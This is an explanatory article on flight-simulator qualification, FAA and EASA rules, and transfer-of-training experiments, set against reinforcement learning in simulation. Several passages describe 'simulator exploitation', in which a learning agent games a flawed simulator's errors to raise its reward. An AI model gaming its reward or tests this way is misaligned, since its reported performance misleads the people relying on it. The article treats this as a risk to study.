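# Flight simulators and hardware-in-the-loop testing as precedents for simulated trial and error

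## What flight simulators, test rigs and learning agents have in common

A flight simulator reproduces an aircraft's behaviour so that a pilot can practise on the ground. Aerospace engineers use similar mathematical models to test flight computers before those computers control a real vehicle. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error, use simulators to train programs that later steer robots or aircraft. In each case, a mistake that could kill people in the air does no harm in the model. Aviation regulators have spent decades deciding how far a simulator may replace an aircraft, mostly with human pilots in mind. A program that searches for the highest score poses a different problem, because it can exploit the simulator's errors to raise that score.

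### Losing an engine at take-off

Suppose a twin-engined aircraft loses one engine just after takeoff. The working engine pushes the nose towards the failed one, and if the failed engine's propeller keeps turning in the airflow, it adds drag on that side. The pilot has a few seconds to stop the turn, mostly with the rudder, and keep the speed up. A wrong response can be worse than the failure itself, which is why the Flight Safety Foundation (1999) republished a report on crews who reacted inappropriately to engine malfunctions.

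Airlines used to practise this in real airliners. A pilot writing in Air Facts Journal remembers an instructor and several students taking up an empty DC-8 or DC-10 to rehearse engine failures on take-off. He calls it great training, but says the cost and risk were unsustainable. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Preliminary report* (2010) describes one such exercise at Darwin in March 2010, in which the training captain of an Embraer EMB-120 pulled the left power lever back to idle. This simulated the failure of both the engine and the system that turns a failed engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. The pilot being tested let the speed fall and the aircraft bank towards the idle engine. He then added power on the right and switched on the yaw damper, which made the aircraft harder to control. The captain did not restore power, and both men died. The operator afterwards moved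 most of its proficiency checks on the type to a simulator.

A pilot in that simulator faces the same failure with the same few seconds to respond, and after a crash the instructor puts the aircraft back on the runway. Engineers can test a flight computer against the same failure on a rig that sends it simulated sensor readings and passes its rudder commands to a model of the aircraft. They call this a hardware-in-the-loop test when the real computer runs against the model in real time. A learning agent, a program that improves its behaviour by trial and error using a numerical score, can encounter the failure entirely in software.

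In control engineering, the plant is the physical system that the controller acts on, here the aircraft with its engines and actuators. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as how much rudder to apply at a given speed and rate of turn. The reward is a score, which a designer might set up to add a point for every second near the runway heading and subtract a thousand for hitting the ground.

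All three exercises run in closed loop: the controller's outputs change the simulated plant, and the plant's response becomes the controller's next inputs. Too little rudder in the first second makes the aircraft harder to control in the next. In an open-loop test, engineers might play recorded sensor data into the flight computer and compare its commands with the expected ones, but the commands don't affect the data that follows. Such a test can find a wrong sign in the code, but not a controller whose repeated overcorrections would leave the aircraft upside down.

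Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the real system in a particular respect, and which respects matter depends on who or what is using the simulator. A pilot needs convincing sensations, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission lists visual, motion, tactile and acoustic cues among those that simulators provide. A flight computer needs the right electrical signals at the right time. A learning agent that reads only speeds and angles does not benefit from a realistic view of the runway, but an error in the modelled drag of a stopped propeller directly affects what it learns.

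A simulator also has a validity range, the set of conditions in which somebody has shown that it matches the real system. The US Federal Aviation Administration ran into this limit when it rewrote its training rules. In *Advanced Simulation* (1980), the agency observed that manufacturers had built simulators around the manoeuvres that crews already flew in training aircraft, so the simulators could not reproduce flight near thunderstorms or landings on icy runways. It also conceded that nobody could collect flight-test data for every runway surface and contaminant, so simulators would use other data to extend stopping distances measured on dry runways to wet and icy ones. That is a sensible compromise, but the simulator's results for unmeasured conditions look just like the well-founded ones.

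### Why trial and error needs resets

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning contains an assumption about starting again. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, set it out. An agent begins in a state s₀, which comes from a fixed distribution of starting states, and follows its policy π. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

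where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. To learn how good a policy is by trying it, the agent has to begin again from s₀, and typical training programs do so thousands or millions of times. The return to a starting state after each trial is the episodic reset. In software it costs almost nothing, since the program only has to load the opening values again.

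Sharma and colleagues also note that common training environments reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, after a few seconds or minutes of activity. A person who stepped in every few hours or days would reset the agent once per 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, about a thousandth as often. When they made resets scarce in their own set of simulated robot tasks, agents often got stuck, and both standard methods and methods that other researchers had designed for learning without resets struggled.

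Someone has to arrange for a physical robot to be reset between attempts. *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes the usual methods, a hand-written routine or a person who carries the robot back, and proposes that the agent learn a second policy for returning to the start. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that some popular algorithms do not need resets in principle, yet fail at hard tasks without them. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) helps to explain why. In its experiments, agents learned faster when they were sent back to the start with a fixed probability before each action. In problems small enough to solve with a table of values, these resets changed which situations the agent practised but not the best policy.

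A crashed aircraft cannot be reset, so flight lacks a property called ergodicity: for any two states s and s′, some policy leads from s to s′ with certainty. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They point out that most exploration methods with proven guarantees assume ergodicity, but most physical systems lack it. Their example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover by itself after hitting the ground.

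*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a puzzle called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why even a clever agent needs outside information to avoid fatal actions without also missing good ones. An untried action may lead to a permanently good state or a permanently bad one, and the agent cannot tell which from past experience. Trying the action risks getting stuck in the bad state, while avoiding it risks forgoing the good one for ever. The paper's remedy is to let the agent ask a mentor. Moldovan and Abbeel instead have the user set a probability δ, and the agent may follow only policies that let it get home with at least that probability whenever somebody recalls it. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases efficiently), so they impose a stricter condition that a computer can check. Their agent still needs a prior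 belief about how the helicopter behaves, so it must have some model before the first flight.

The effect also shows up in experiments. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1 to control how severe and widespread irreversible states are in eight robot-manipulation settings. As the level rose, the performance of agents that learned without resets collapsed. The experimenters ruled out plain difficulty as the cause by using versions with identical geometry but reversible states. The experiments ran in simulators, which, unlike any laboratory bench, could also reliably label whether the agent could still have recovered from a given state.

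The trainer can reset the simulation after a fatal error and lose nothing. The agent must still be penalized for the error, perhaps by a thousand points, if it is to learn anything.

### Three uses of simulation

Airlines use simulators to train people who can already fly. The FAA built this into its 1980 plan, whose middle phase admitted only experienced pilots who had already qualified at least as second in command on an aircraft of the same group. The final phase allowed for candidates with less experience, so the agency required high fidelity. By that reasoning, an agent that starts with random actions needs the most accurate simulator of all, because it has no experience of real flying to help it recognize an unrealistic response.

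Pilots also bring their own motives to the simulator. One commenter on the plan objected that crews grow complacent because "a simulator cannot crash". The FAA replied that nearly the opposite was true, and that self-esteem, peer pressure and being watched by an employer could weigh more heavily than the stress of flying the aeroplane. The plan even required the sound of a crash after a landing beyond the limits of the landing gear. The agency gave no measurements of these pressures, but its claim is plausible for professionals whose jobs depend on the check. The pressures don't apply to a learning agent, because the reward function alone determines how much a crash matters to its training.

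Engineers also use simulation to test a controller they have already designed. If the model is wrong, the test may miss a fault or report one that does not exist, but the controller stays the same. Testing and design are not fully separate, since a team that adjusts its code after every failed run is conducting a slow search. But the engineers can give a reason for each change, and they make a few dozen changes rather than the few million a learning agent might make.

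The remaining use is to produce the controller by search. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) note in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that learning in simulation can be faster, cheaper and safer than learning on a robot. They also warn that the learning algorithm can use any physical impossibility the model permits, and will do so if that raises the score, possibly producing a policy that damages the real machine. Such a gain, which disappears in reality, is called simulator exploitation.

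For a learning agent, the simulator helps to design the behaviour as well as test it. Every trial influences which behaviour is kept, so the simulator's errors shape the finished policy. A good score in the same simulator is weak evidence that the policy will work outside it, because training selected for that score. Suppose that a model of engine failure keeps the rudder effective at speeds too low for the real one to work. A pilot might pick up a bad habit, and a test engineer might pass a bad controller. A learning agent may come to rely entirely on flying slowly to recover.

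### From the Link Trainer to simulated exploration

MAPS Air Museum's *Link C 3 Trainer* (2024) calls the Link trainer the first true flight simulator. The machine contained no computer. Valves on the control wheel and pedals let a vacuum work bellows that tilted and turned the cockpit. The student flew by instruments and heard radio messages from an instructor at a desk, where a three-wheeled device known as the crab traced the course on a map. Ohio State University's history of computer graphics and simulation dates Ed Link's commercial breakthrough to the period when the Army Air Corps took over the US air mail, which soon met with disaster. Virtually all of the air force's cadets went on to take blind-flying instruction in a Link, which could teach that one part of flying without being mistaken for an aeroplane.

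Later simulators calculated the aircraft's response, first with electronic circuits and then with digital computers, and regulators let them replace more flying in real aircraft as they improved. The FAA describes how this happened in the United States. From 1954, airlines could use a simulator for all but four of the manoeuvres in a pilot's proficiency check. Visual displays came on the market in the late 1960s, and a 1973 rule change cut the flying time in a real aircraft for an airline transport certificate to about an hour and a half. From 1978, pilots could keep up their recent landing experience in a simulator approved for landings.

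The 1980 plan went much further. Its last phase moved everything into the simulator except training in a stationary aeroplane, the check on a normal route and supervised experience on the line. Candidates for an airline transport certificate still needed 1,500 hours of flight time. The FAA justified the change partly by the 67 training accidents at US carriers since 1962, six of them fatal, and partly by cost, since it would save more than 73 million gallons of fuel a year. Of the 28 comments that arrived in time, 24 strongly favoured the proposal. One late objector complained that nobody had shown the plan would not reduce safety. The agency cited two operational studies and added that NASA had landed men on the Moon who had never flown the craft before. Those astronauts were already expert pilots, so their landings are little evidence of what a simulator can do for a beginner.

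Regulators demanded better simulators in exchange for allowing wider use. The FAA's *AC 121-14C*, guidance from August 1980, sorted simulators into five levels and allowed more training in the more sophisticated ones. A later rule, in effect since 2007, still ties permitted use to qualification, the regulator's finding that a particular simulator may be used for stated training tasks. The FAA states in the rule's preamble that a simulator may cover up to 100 per cent of required training, testing and checking, depending on its level.

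Reinforcement learning started in simulators and games and moved to the physical world later, where its researchers made a similar proposal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an exploring agent may destroy itself or enter a state that it cannot leave. Designers can write in an override, such as making a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground, but only for dangers they have foreseen. One alternative the paper lists is "simulated exploration", in which the agent learns about danger in a simulator and then behaves more cautiously in reality. The paper adds that some real exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), which presents its main result as a negative one for safe exploration, also lists simulation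 as an approach, with driving as the example.

### The question and the evidence

Aviation bounds simulator error in several ways, including comparison with flight data, limits on what a simulator may be used for, and supervised experience in the real aircraft afterwards. These methods may not all work when the user is an optimiser, which may run millions of trials in whichever part of the model yields the highest reward. The evidence on which ones still work is of several kinds and varies in strength.

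- Measurements of a simulator against the aircraft show how well the two agree in the conditions that somebody flew and recorded.
- Experiments on pilots can show transfer of training, the effect of simulator practice on performance in the real aircraft.
- Accident investigations reveal how a particular simulator or test missed a particular danger, though not how often others caught one.
- From records of rehearsals one can learn which failures crews and controllers had practised before they met them, but seldom what would have happened without the practice.
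- Certification rules document what regulators accept as proof, which is a judgement informed by experience and not a measurement.
- Theory can establish that optimisation must overstate performance under given assumptions. It does not say how large the error will be for a given aircraft.
- Experiments on learning agents show whether exploitation actually happens, usually in simulators simple enough for people to see what went wrong.
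- Flight tests put a policy from a simulator on a real vehicle, and settle the matter for the conditions flown.

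## How a flight simulator is checked against the real aircraft

An airline cannot count simulator hours towards a pilot's required training until a regulator has examined the simulator. In the United States, the rules for this examination are in Part 60 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA adopted in 2006 to combine requirements from several training rules and advisory circulars. *Flight Simulators* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counts 1,181 devices under FAA oversight at the end of 2025. About 60 organisations manage these devices, including airlines, aircraft manufacturers and training companies. Part 60 calls these organisations sponsors.

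A test pilot flies a manoeuvre in the real aircraft while instruments record the control movements and the aircraft's response. Engineers then start the simulator from the same condition, replay the same control movements and plot the simulator's response over the recording. The simulator passes if the two curves agree within a set tolerance.

### Flight data and the test guide

The FAA's *14 CFR Part 60 (2016)* requires the sponsor to supply the manufacturer's flight-test data and any later data on changes that affect how the aircraft flies. For each manoeuvre, the flight-test plan must give the pilot's control inputs, the weather, the starting conditions, and the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. A heavier aircraft accelerates more slowly, and the centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds to the elevator, so testing the simulator with the wrong loading could fail a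 good model or pass a bad one. The FAA notes that inexperienced suppliers often send data that are irrelevant, badly labelled or vague about the starting conditions, and that it has had to refuse them.

Part 60 also lets the FAA accept reference data that were not measured in flight, including predictions, output from engineering simulations and figures from pilots' operating manuals. For a new aircraft type, the agency may grant an interim qualification, normally for no more than two years, based on predicted data supported by a limited set of flight tests. A match with an engineering simulation shows only that two models agree, and both may contain the same error.

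The sponsor assembles the results in a Qualification Test Guide. For every test, the guide gives the starting conditions, the procedure, the tolerances, the reference data with their source, and the simulator's dated results. It also lists the quantities that the test "drives" or "constrains", which the operator or computer holds to set values instead of the model calculating them. Reviewers need this list because a quantity that the computer forces to follow the recording provides no evidence about the model.

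The comparison can be written down simply. Let u(t) be the recorded control input, y(t) the aircraft's recorded response and ŷ(t) the simulator's response to the same input. A test that compares whole time histories then asks whether

|ŷ(t) − y(t)| ≤ ε for every moment t in the test,

where ε is the tolerance for that variable. Some tests compare a single instant instead, which the FAA calls a snapshot. The aircraft must then be in a steady state from four seconds before that instant until one second after it. Without this rule, a sponsor could pick the moment at which two quite different curves happened to cross.

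Once the simulator has passed, the sponsor adds the results of the tests that FAA staff witnessed to the Qualification Test Guide. This document then becomes the Master Qualification Test Guide, the reference for later checks.

### An engine failure on the take-off run

Table A2A of Part 60 lists the objective tests for full flight simulators of aeroplanes, including one that reproduces an engine failure during take-off. In the version printed in the Federal Register (2016), the simulated engine must fail within 1 knot of the speed at which the real one failed. The limit is tight because the force from the rudder grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. At 100 knots, an error of 1 knot changes the force by about 2 per cent, while an error of 10 knots changes it by about 20 per cent, which could make a poor model of the rudder pass the test or a good one fail.

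The thrust must also fall as the mathematical model of the engine predicts. If the test aircraft had a different engine from the simulated one, the sponsor may run a further test from the same starting conditions, using the thrust recorded in the flight test. Any remaining mismatch must then come from something other than the thrust, such as the model of the rudder or the tyres.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the engineers plot airspeed, the thrust of each engine, rudder position, heading and distance from the runway centreline. The real aircraft swerved at most 24 feet before the rudder brought it back, and the tolerance is 5 feet. The simulator swerves 27 feet, so it passes. If it swerved 31 feet, it would fail by 2 feet, and the engineers would check whether the model's rudder was too weak or its dead engine produced too much drag.

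The engineers might also have a model with both a rudder that is too strong and an engine that drags too much. At this speed the two errors could nearly cancel and leave the swerve about right. A test at a different speed, or with the engine in a different state, would be needed to expose them, so a set of varied tests is more useful than the same number of similar ones. The table also includes a runway acceleration test, in which the engineers must record time and distance for at least 80 per cent of the period from brake release to a reference take-off speed.

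The FAA uses engineering judgement when it applies the tolerances, taking into account how the test pilot flew the manoeuvre and how the engineers gathered the data. If its evaluators find a problem with a result, the sponsor may be able to repeat the test or amend the guide. A simulator that misses the standard for one level may still qualify at a lower one.

### How far the agreement extends

A passed test is good evidence that the simulator reproduces the tested manoeuvre, because its results were compared with data from the real aircraft. It is also fair evidence about similar manoeuvres. Simulators calculate forces from physical equations and tables of aerodynamic data, so a model that matches the aircraft at several speeds and weights is probably close at the speeds and weights in between. Confidence should fall as conditions move away from the tested ones, but a list of passed tests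 is not enough to determine how quickly it should fall.

The flights used to check a simulator may also have helped to build its model. Part 60 calls for a flight-test plan with the manoeuvres needed both to program the simulation and to validate it. If engineers adjusted the model until it matched those flights, later agreement with the same flights partly shows that the adjustment worked. A statistician would want some flights left out of the adjustment and used only for the final check.

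Flight-test recordings cover only what test pilots had reason to do. They are unlikely to include swinging the rudder from stop to stop twice a second just above the stall, which could damage the aircraft. The simulator still calculates a response to that input, but the response could be wrong by any amount without affecting the test results. This hardly matters for crews who fly normally, but an optimiser may try inputs that the tests don't cover.

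Replaying a recording is also an open-loop test. A pilot would react to any drift from the recorded path, and the reaction could hide a small error or make it grow. The simulator therefore needs a second test in which a pilot flies it.

### What pilots add

The sponsor designates a pilot qualified on the aircraft to fly all the tasks listed for the simulator's level. That pilot must confirm that the simulator performs and handles like the aircraft within the normal operating envelope. An FAA pilot then makes a separate assessment. According to GAO, the first evaluation typically takes a team of inspectors and engineers three days on site.

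When instruments can measure a quantity, a pilot's impression is a poor substitute for a recording. Pilots are useful for finding problems that no test covers. A pilot may notice that the simulated aircraft feels wrong in a crosswind without knowing which number in the model is at fault. But a pilot who has spent more time in simulators than in the aircraft may think an error common to those simulators is normal.

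The judgement also depends on somebody knowing the aircraft, and GAO found that the FAA's inspectors lack many of the necessary type ratings, the qualifications to fly particular types. The simulators represent more than 230 aircraft models, which would require about 110 ratings. The inspectors together hold about 35, which cover the most common aircraft. The sponsor must provide someone who knows the aircraft in question, so the FAA relies on an expert chosen by the organisation that wants the approval. If the aircraft has not yet received its type certificate, the sponsor's pilot may instead be qualified on one of similar size and configuration.

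### Levels A to D and the limits on cues

The FAA sorts full flight simulators into Levels A to D, with D the most demanding. Level C and D simulators must have all the working equipment needed to issue a pilot's certificate or rating, while Level A and B simulators need only enough for the part of those requirements they can cover. Simulators at all four levels can qualify for practice in approaching a stall, but only those at Levels C and D can qualify for full stalls and recovery from extreme attitudes. The FAA added full stalls to the standards in 2016. A simulator that fails the Level D sound tests might still qualify at Level C.

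Separate standards for motion and vision require a full flight simulator to have a view out of the cockpit and to provide motion cues at least equivalent to those of a platform that can move in three independent ways, such as pitching, rolling and rising. Most flight training devices, simpler machines that make up about 27 per cent of the FAA's fleet, need neither.

Part 60 also limits transport delay, the time the simulator itself adds between a pilot's input and the response the pilot sees or feels. For the more capable helicopter training devices, the maximum is 150 milliseconds for the instruments and for any motion or visual system. A delay can turn a sensible correction into an overcorrection. If a pilot moves the stick back and forth f times a second, a delay of τ seconds shifts the response by 360 × f × τ degrees of the cycle. At one back-and-forth movement every two seconds, a 150-millisecond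 delay shifts the response by 27 degrees, so the picture is still responding to the earlier movement when the pilot starts to reverse the stick.

For Level 7, the highest level of helicopter training device, the continuous view must span at least 146 by 36 degrees and resolve details of 2 arcminutes, or one-thirtieth of a degree. Meeting these limits is little evidence that the flight model is accurate, so a simulator could have an excellent picture and still model the rudder incorrectly.

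### Approval for one device and a list of tasks

A successful evaluation ends with a Statement of Qualification, which the sponsor must post in or beside the simulator or make available there electronically. It lists the sponsor, the aircraft's make, model, series and configuration, including the engines, and the simulator's level. It also lists the tasks for which the simulator is qualified. The FAA gives training in windshear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction) and circling approaches as examples of exclusions. The sponsor then needs separate permission to use the simulator in a particular training programme.

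The approval applies only to that one simulator. If the sponsor moves it any distance to another location, the qualification lapses automatically until the FAA re-evaluates the simulator or decides that re-evaluation is unnecessary. The qualification also lapses if the sponsor skips required inspections or doesn't replace a missing master test guide within 30 days.

When a simulator component fails, nobody may knowingly use the simulator for a manoeuvre that depends on that component. If the weather radar is broken, for example, a crew could still practise engine failures but not the use of the radar. The sponsor normally has 30 days to repair the component, and a list of current faults must be available to everybody who uses the simulator.

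Aircraft change during their working lives, so a simulator can stop matching the aircraft it represents. A sponsor who learns of new data on the aircraft's performance or handling must tell the FAA within 10 days. Within 45 days, the sponsor must either give a schedule for adding the data or explain why the simulator will not include them. Before using a modified simulator for training, the sponsor must notify the FAA and rerun the affected tests. The FAA can also order changes to a simulator when safety requires it.

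Simulators that qualified before 31 May 2016 generally keep the standards of their original approval as long as they continue to meet them. Two simulators with the same level letter may therefore have passed different tests, so the level is less informative than the full record behind it.

### Repeated checks

A simulator needs a functional check within the 24 hours before it is used. The sponsor also inspects it four times a year, at even intervals, and completes the objective tests over the year. FAA staff normally return every 12 months for about four hours. They run about 8 to 15 tests from the master guide and spend most of the remaining time flying the simulator. They may also visit unannounced and watch a training session.

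Repeating the tests is good for finding wear, loose parts and unapproved software changes. It is less useful for finding a mistake in the original model, because the inspectors compare the new results with the guide that the simulator passed at the start. If an error was within the tolerances or outside the tested manoeuvres then, every later inspection could miss it.

GAO found that the number of simulators rose from 190 in 1990 to 1,181 in 2025, while the staff of the FAA programme that checks them grew from 23 to 25. Since 2019 the FAA has allowed up to 36 months between its visits to simulators with good records. One sponsor asked to leave this scheme because it wanted more FAA oversight, but officials told GAO that they would not consider such requests. Another sponsor increased its own inspections to make up for the lost visits. GAO recommended better communication with sponsors but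 did not measure whether simulators on longer intervals were less accurate, so the effect on fidelity remains unknown.

### International standards and Europe's new system

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, publishes criteria for simulators in its manual Doc 9625, but national authorities grant the approvals. FAA officials told GAO that the 2016 changes had brought Part 60 closer to ICAO's standards. The changes also let the FAA accept justified departures from its own tests, partly so that a simulator approved in several countries need not go through nearly identical tests for each approval.

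Europe has now changed its method more radically. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781*, dated 8 April 2026, amends the requirements for simulators and for their use in training, testing and checking. *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes a move from fixed device types and levels to an approach based on what each device can do. Under EASA's *ED Decision 2026/007/R* (2026), a device receives a "capability signature", and a training organisation can use a "task-to-tool" method to match the device to the exercise. EASA says this method is optional and plans to hold its first general information session on the new rules in December 2026.

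A single letter doesn't show differences between simulators that matter for particular exercises. Practising an engine failure requires the right swing of the nose and the right pedal forces, while practising radio navigation may require neither. To choose a device by its signature, however, a person has to know which capabilities the exercise requires.

### Headsets as a test of the rules

Extended-reality simulators are a new kind of simulator being judged by older standards. They use headsets that either show a wholly virtual cockpit or combine computer images with a view of real controls. In 2024, Loft Dynamics received FAA qualification for a virtual-reality simulator, the first in the United States according to the company (AIN, *Loft Dynamics Secures FAA Recognition for Virtual Reality Flight Simulator*, 2024). By the time of GAO's audit, the FAA had qualified two extended-reality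 devices by granting departures from the normal tests.

The FAA followed with general guidance in *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification with Extended Reality Systems* (2026). The bulletin is dated 5 June, though Vasile (2026), in *How Extended Reality Could Help Shape Pilot Training*, says it was released in July and calls it the first framework for bringing extended reality into pilot training. The bulletin covers helicopter flight training devices at Levels 4 to 7, for a single pilot, and excludes full flight simulators while research continues. The FAA sets no binding minimum standard for the headsets because it found little published research on what they need to achieve.

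Several existing tests do not suit headsets. Inspectors normally measure contrast and brightness with an instrument that cannot take the same readings inside a headset. Some common headsets also cannot show the required 146 by 36 degree field of view at once, although the wearer can see a wide scene by turning their head. Levels 6 and 7 require a replica cockpit, and a virtual panel does not qualify, so the sponsor has to justify a departure from the rule. Levels 4 and 5 require only a cockpit good enough for the approved tasks.

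The headset also introduces errors that a conventional simulator cannot have. A pilot may reach for a virtual switch and find the real one somewhere else, so the FAA recommends that the two be no more than 10 millimetres apart. It also recommends that the image update within 20 milliseconds of a head movement, whereas Part 60 allows 150 milliseconds for a response to the controls. A delayed image can make the wearer sick, and the bulletin cites studies in which more than 20 per cent of participants may have had simulator sickness. Some evidence suggests that a wider field of view makes sickness worse, in which case greater visual fidelity could leave a pilot less able to train.

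When the old measurements are inconclusive, the FAA looks at the pilots' results. A sponsor may at first use the headset for only part of a course, then increase its use with each successive group of students. Examiners rate each group task by task and record how many students pass and how many attempts they need. If training with the headset is ineffective, performance should fall as its share of the training rises. Permission to use the headset is generally temporary while the sponsor collects these data.

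This kind of evidence is closer to the purpose of training than two matching curves are, but it can also be incomplete. The final assessment may take place in the aircraft or in a simulator. If a sponsor uses a simulator, the FAA expects it to be one approved for proficiency checks, typically a full flight simulator. Good results there would show that practice in the headset carries over to another simulator, but only a test in flight can directly measure transfer of training to the aircraft.

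## Experiments on whether simulator practice improves real flying

Researchers measure transfer of training by randomly dividing learners into groups. One group practises in the simulator as well as flying, while a control group learns only in the aircraft. Examiners then test everyone in the aircraft. If the simulator group reaches the required standard after fewer hours in the air, the simulator practice helped. Without the control group, researchers could credit the simulator with progress that came from the flying.

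That design is called a true transfer experiment. A quasi-transfer experiment replaces the aircraft with a second simulator, or with the same simulator with more of its features switched on. In *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, Zaal, Schroeder and Chung found no true transfer experiment that used an airliner. Such a test would be expensive and possibly dangerous, and it would disrupt an airline's training. Most experiments on airline pilots are therefore quasi-transfer experiments, which cannot reveal an error that both simulators share. The simulator that replaces the aircraft is sometimes crude. *Effectiveness of Computer-based Flight Simulation* measured transfer from a desktop computer game to a basic Link trainer in 71 people who had never flown.

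### Aircraft hours saved per simulator hour

The usual measure of benefit is the transfer effectiveness ratio. If the control group needs Y₀ hours in the aircraft to reach the standard, and a group with x simulator hours needs Yₓ, then

transfer effectiveness ratio = (Y₀ − Yₓ) / x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trainees need 10 hours in the aircraft to learn to handle an engine failure. After 2 hours in a simulator they need only 7, a saving of 3 hours, so the ratio is 3/2, or 1.5. After 4 simulator hours they need 6 aircraft hours, and the ratio falls to 4/4, or 1. The last 2 simulator hours saved only 1 hour of flying, so the incremental ratio for those hours is 1/2, or 0.5.

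The ratio falls because trainees quickly learn what the simulator teaches well, such as which pedal to press and the order of the checks. Further practice improves skills that are already good enough, and trainees still have to learn in the air whatever the simulator reproduces badly. A ratio below zero would mean that the practice had made pilots slower to learn. *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming* (Ranaudo, 2018) describes the likely mechanism, in which a habit from one setting interferes with performance in another.

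Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured the decline in a true transfer experiment. They assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a simple trainer for light aircraft, and compared how many hours each group needed in a Piper Cherokee to pass the private pilot's flight check.

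| Trainer hours | Students who passed | Average aircraft hours | Hours saved per trainer hour | Hours saved per added trainer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 45.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 13 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

An hour in the trainer cost $16 with an instructor, and an hour in the aircraft cost $22. More trainer time therefore saved money only while each extra hour replaced more than 16/22, or about 0.73, of an hour in the air. The students' savings in flight time fell below that level between the fourth and fifth hours in the trainer. This calculation leaves out danger. An airline might still prefer to practise engine failures in a simulator even if each hour replaced much less flight time, because practising them in the aircraft can kill the crew.

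The averages include only students who passed, and the pass rate ranged from 93 per cent in the 3-hour group to 59 per cent in the 11-hour group. With only 14 and 17 students in those groups, chance could explain the difference, but the gap still makes the comparison less reliable. Slower students also had to take their checks at about the same time as everyone else because the term was ending. When Povenmire and Roscoe instead estimated when each student's skill had reached the standard, they found almost the same average savings but much more variation between students. Differences between the groups as large as these would arise by chance about 29 times in 100. The steady decline in benefit is plausible, but the ratios are too imprecise to plan a course around.

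The same kind of trainer had saved 11.0 hours in Povenmire and Roscoe's 1969 experiment, compared with 7.2 in the later one on a comparable measure. The difference could be due to chance. Povenmire and Roscoe also suspected that the instructors had lost patience with trainers that kept breaking down, and that they kept trainer sessions for bad weather instead of holding them when students would learn most.

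In a 1992 meta-analysis for the US Navy's training research centre, Hays and colleagues pooled results from many more experiments. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training*, the centre examined 247 articles and reports but found only 26 experiments with enough information to pool, 19 of them on jet pilots. In more than 90 per cent of the jet comparisons, pilots who trained in both simulator and aircraft did better than those who trained in the aircraft alone. This is good evidence that simulators usually help jet pilots. But the percentage does not show how much they help, and published studies may overrepresent simulators that worked.

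### The dispute over moving platforms

Most airline simulators stand on a hexapod, a platform with six extending legs that tilts and shifts the cockpit. It can push a pilot sideways when an engine fails, but its legs soon reach their limits, so it cannot reproduce a long acceleration. Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman argue in *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* that the intuition "The airplane moves, so the simulator must move" is not enough to justify such expensive equipment.

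The FAA and the Volpe Center, a US government transport research institute, tested the claim in three quasi-transfer experiments, which Zaal and colleagues summarise. In each experiment, some pilots trained with the simulator's motion platform on and others with it off, and then all of them flew a check with it on.

In the first experiment, 42 crews practised an engine failure on take-off in a simulator of a twin-engined turboprop. The researchers found no difference that would matter in operation, but the simulator did not reproduce the sideways acceleration pilots feel when the nose swings, which may be the most useful cue in that emergency. In the second experiment, the researchers tuned the motion of a Boeing 747-400 simulator for the tasks and tested 40 pilots of that aircraft. Those who had trained with motion were slower to respond with the pedals after one of the engine failures and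 held heading and airspeed less accurately on an approach, but they touched down more softly.

These pilots already knew the aircraft, so Bürki-Cohen and Go studied newcomers in *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots*, training 49 newly hired pilots in a Boeing 717 simulator. This time the motion group controlled airspeed better in the check, but the researchers detected few other differences. The motion group also found its training more acceptable.

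Zaal and colleagues suggest that pilots who train without motion learn to get more information from the instruments and the view outside, then use motion as an extra cue when it is available. That would explain the 747 result, but not why the newcomers who trained with motion controlled airspeed better.

Defenders of motion can answer that these experiments used only weak motion. NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator, the largest flight simulator in the world, moves about ten times as far as an ordinary one. Zaal and colleagues used it to train 61 light-aircraft pilots on four difficult airliner tasks, including an engine failure just after take-off. The pilots trained with no motion, with motion that imitated a small or a large hexapod simulator, or with the machine's full motion. All of them flew the final check with full motion.

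The motion used in training had a statistically significant effect on three of the 13 measures of performance: how far along the runway pilots touched down, how often they set off the stall warning again during a stall recovery, and how quickly they pressed the pedal after the engine failure. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. But some of the differences went against the researchers' predictions, and only eight pilots reached the required standard on the landing task before the check.

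Motion may matter more for some skills than for flying in general. In an earlier experiment that Zaal and colleagues describe, people practised correcting the roll of a simulated vehicle. Those who trained with motion cues that lagged the picture by 80 or 200 milliseconds did better afterwards than those who trained with no motion or a 300-millisecond lag. Stall recovery may be another such skill. *Verification of a Motion Cueing Strategy for Stall Recovery Training*, by Zaal, Chung and colleagues, tested eight airline pilots recovering from a high-altitude stall in a 747 simulator under three motion settings. The pilots rolled less and triggered fewer repeat warnings with the enhanced setting, but they were flying with that motion at the time, so the result does not show lasting learning.

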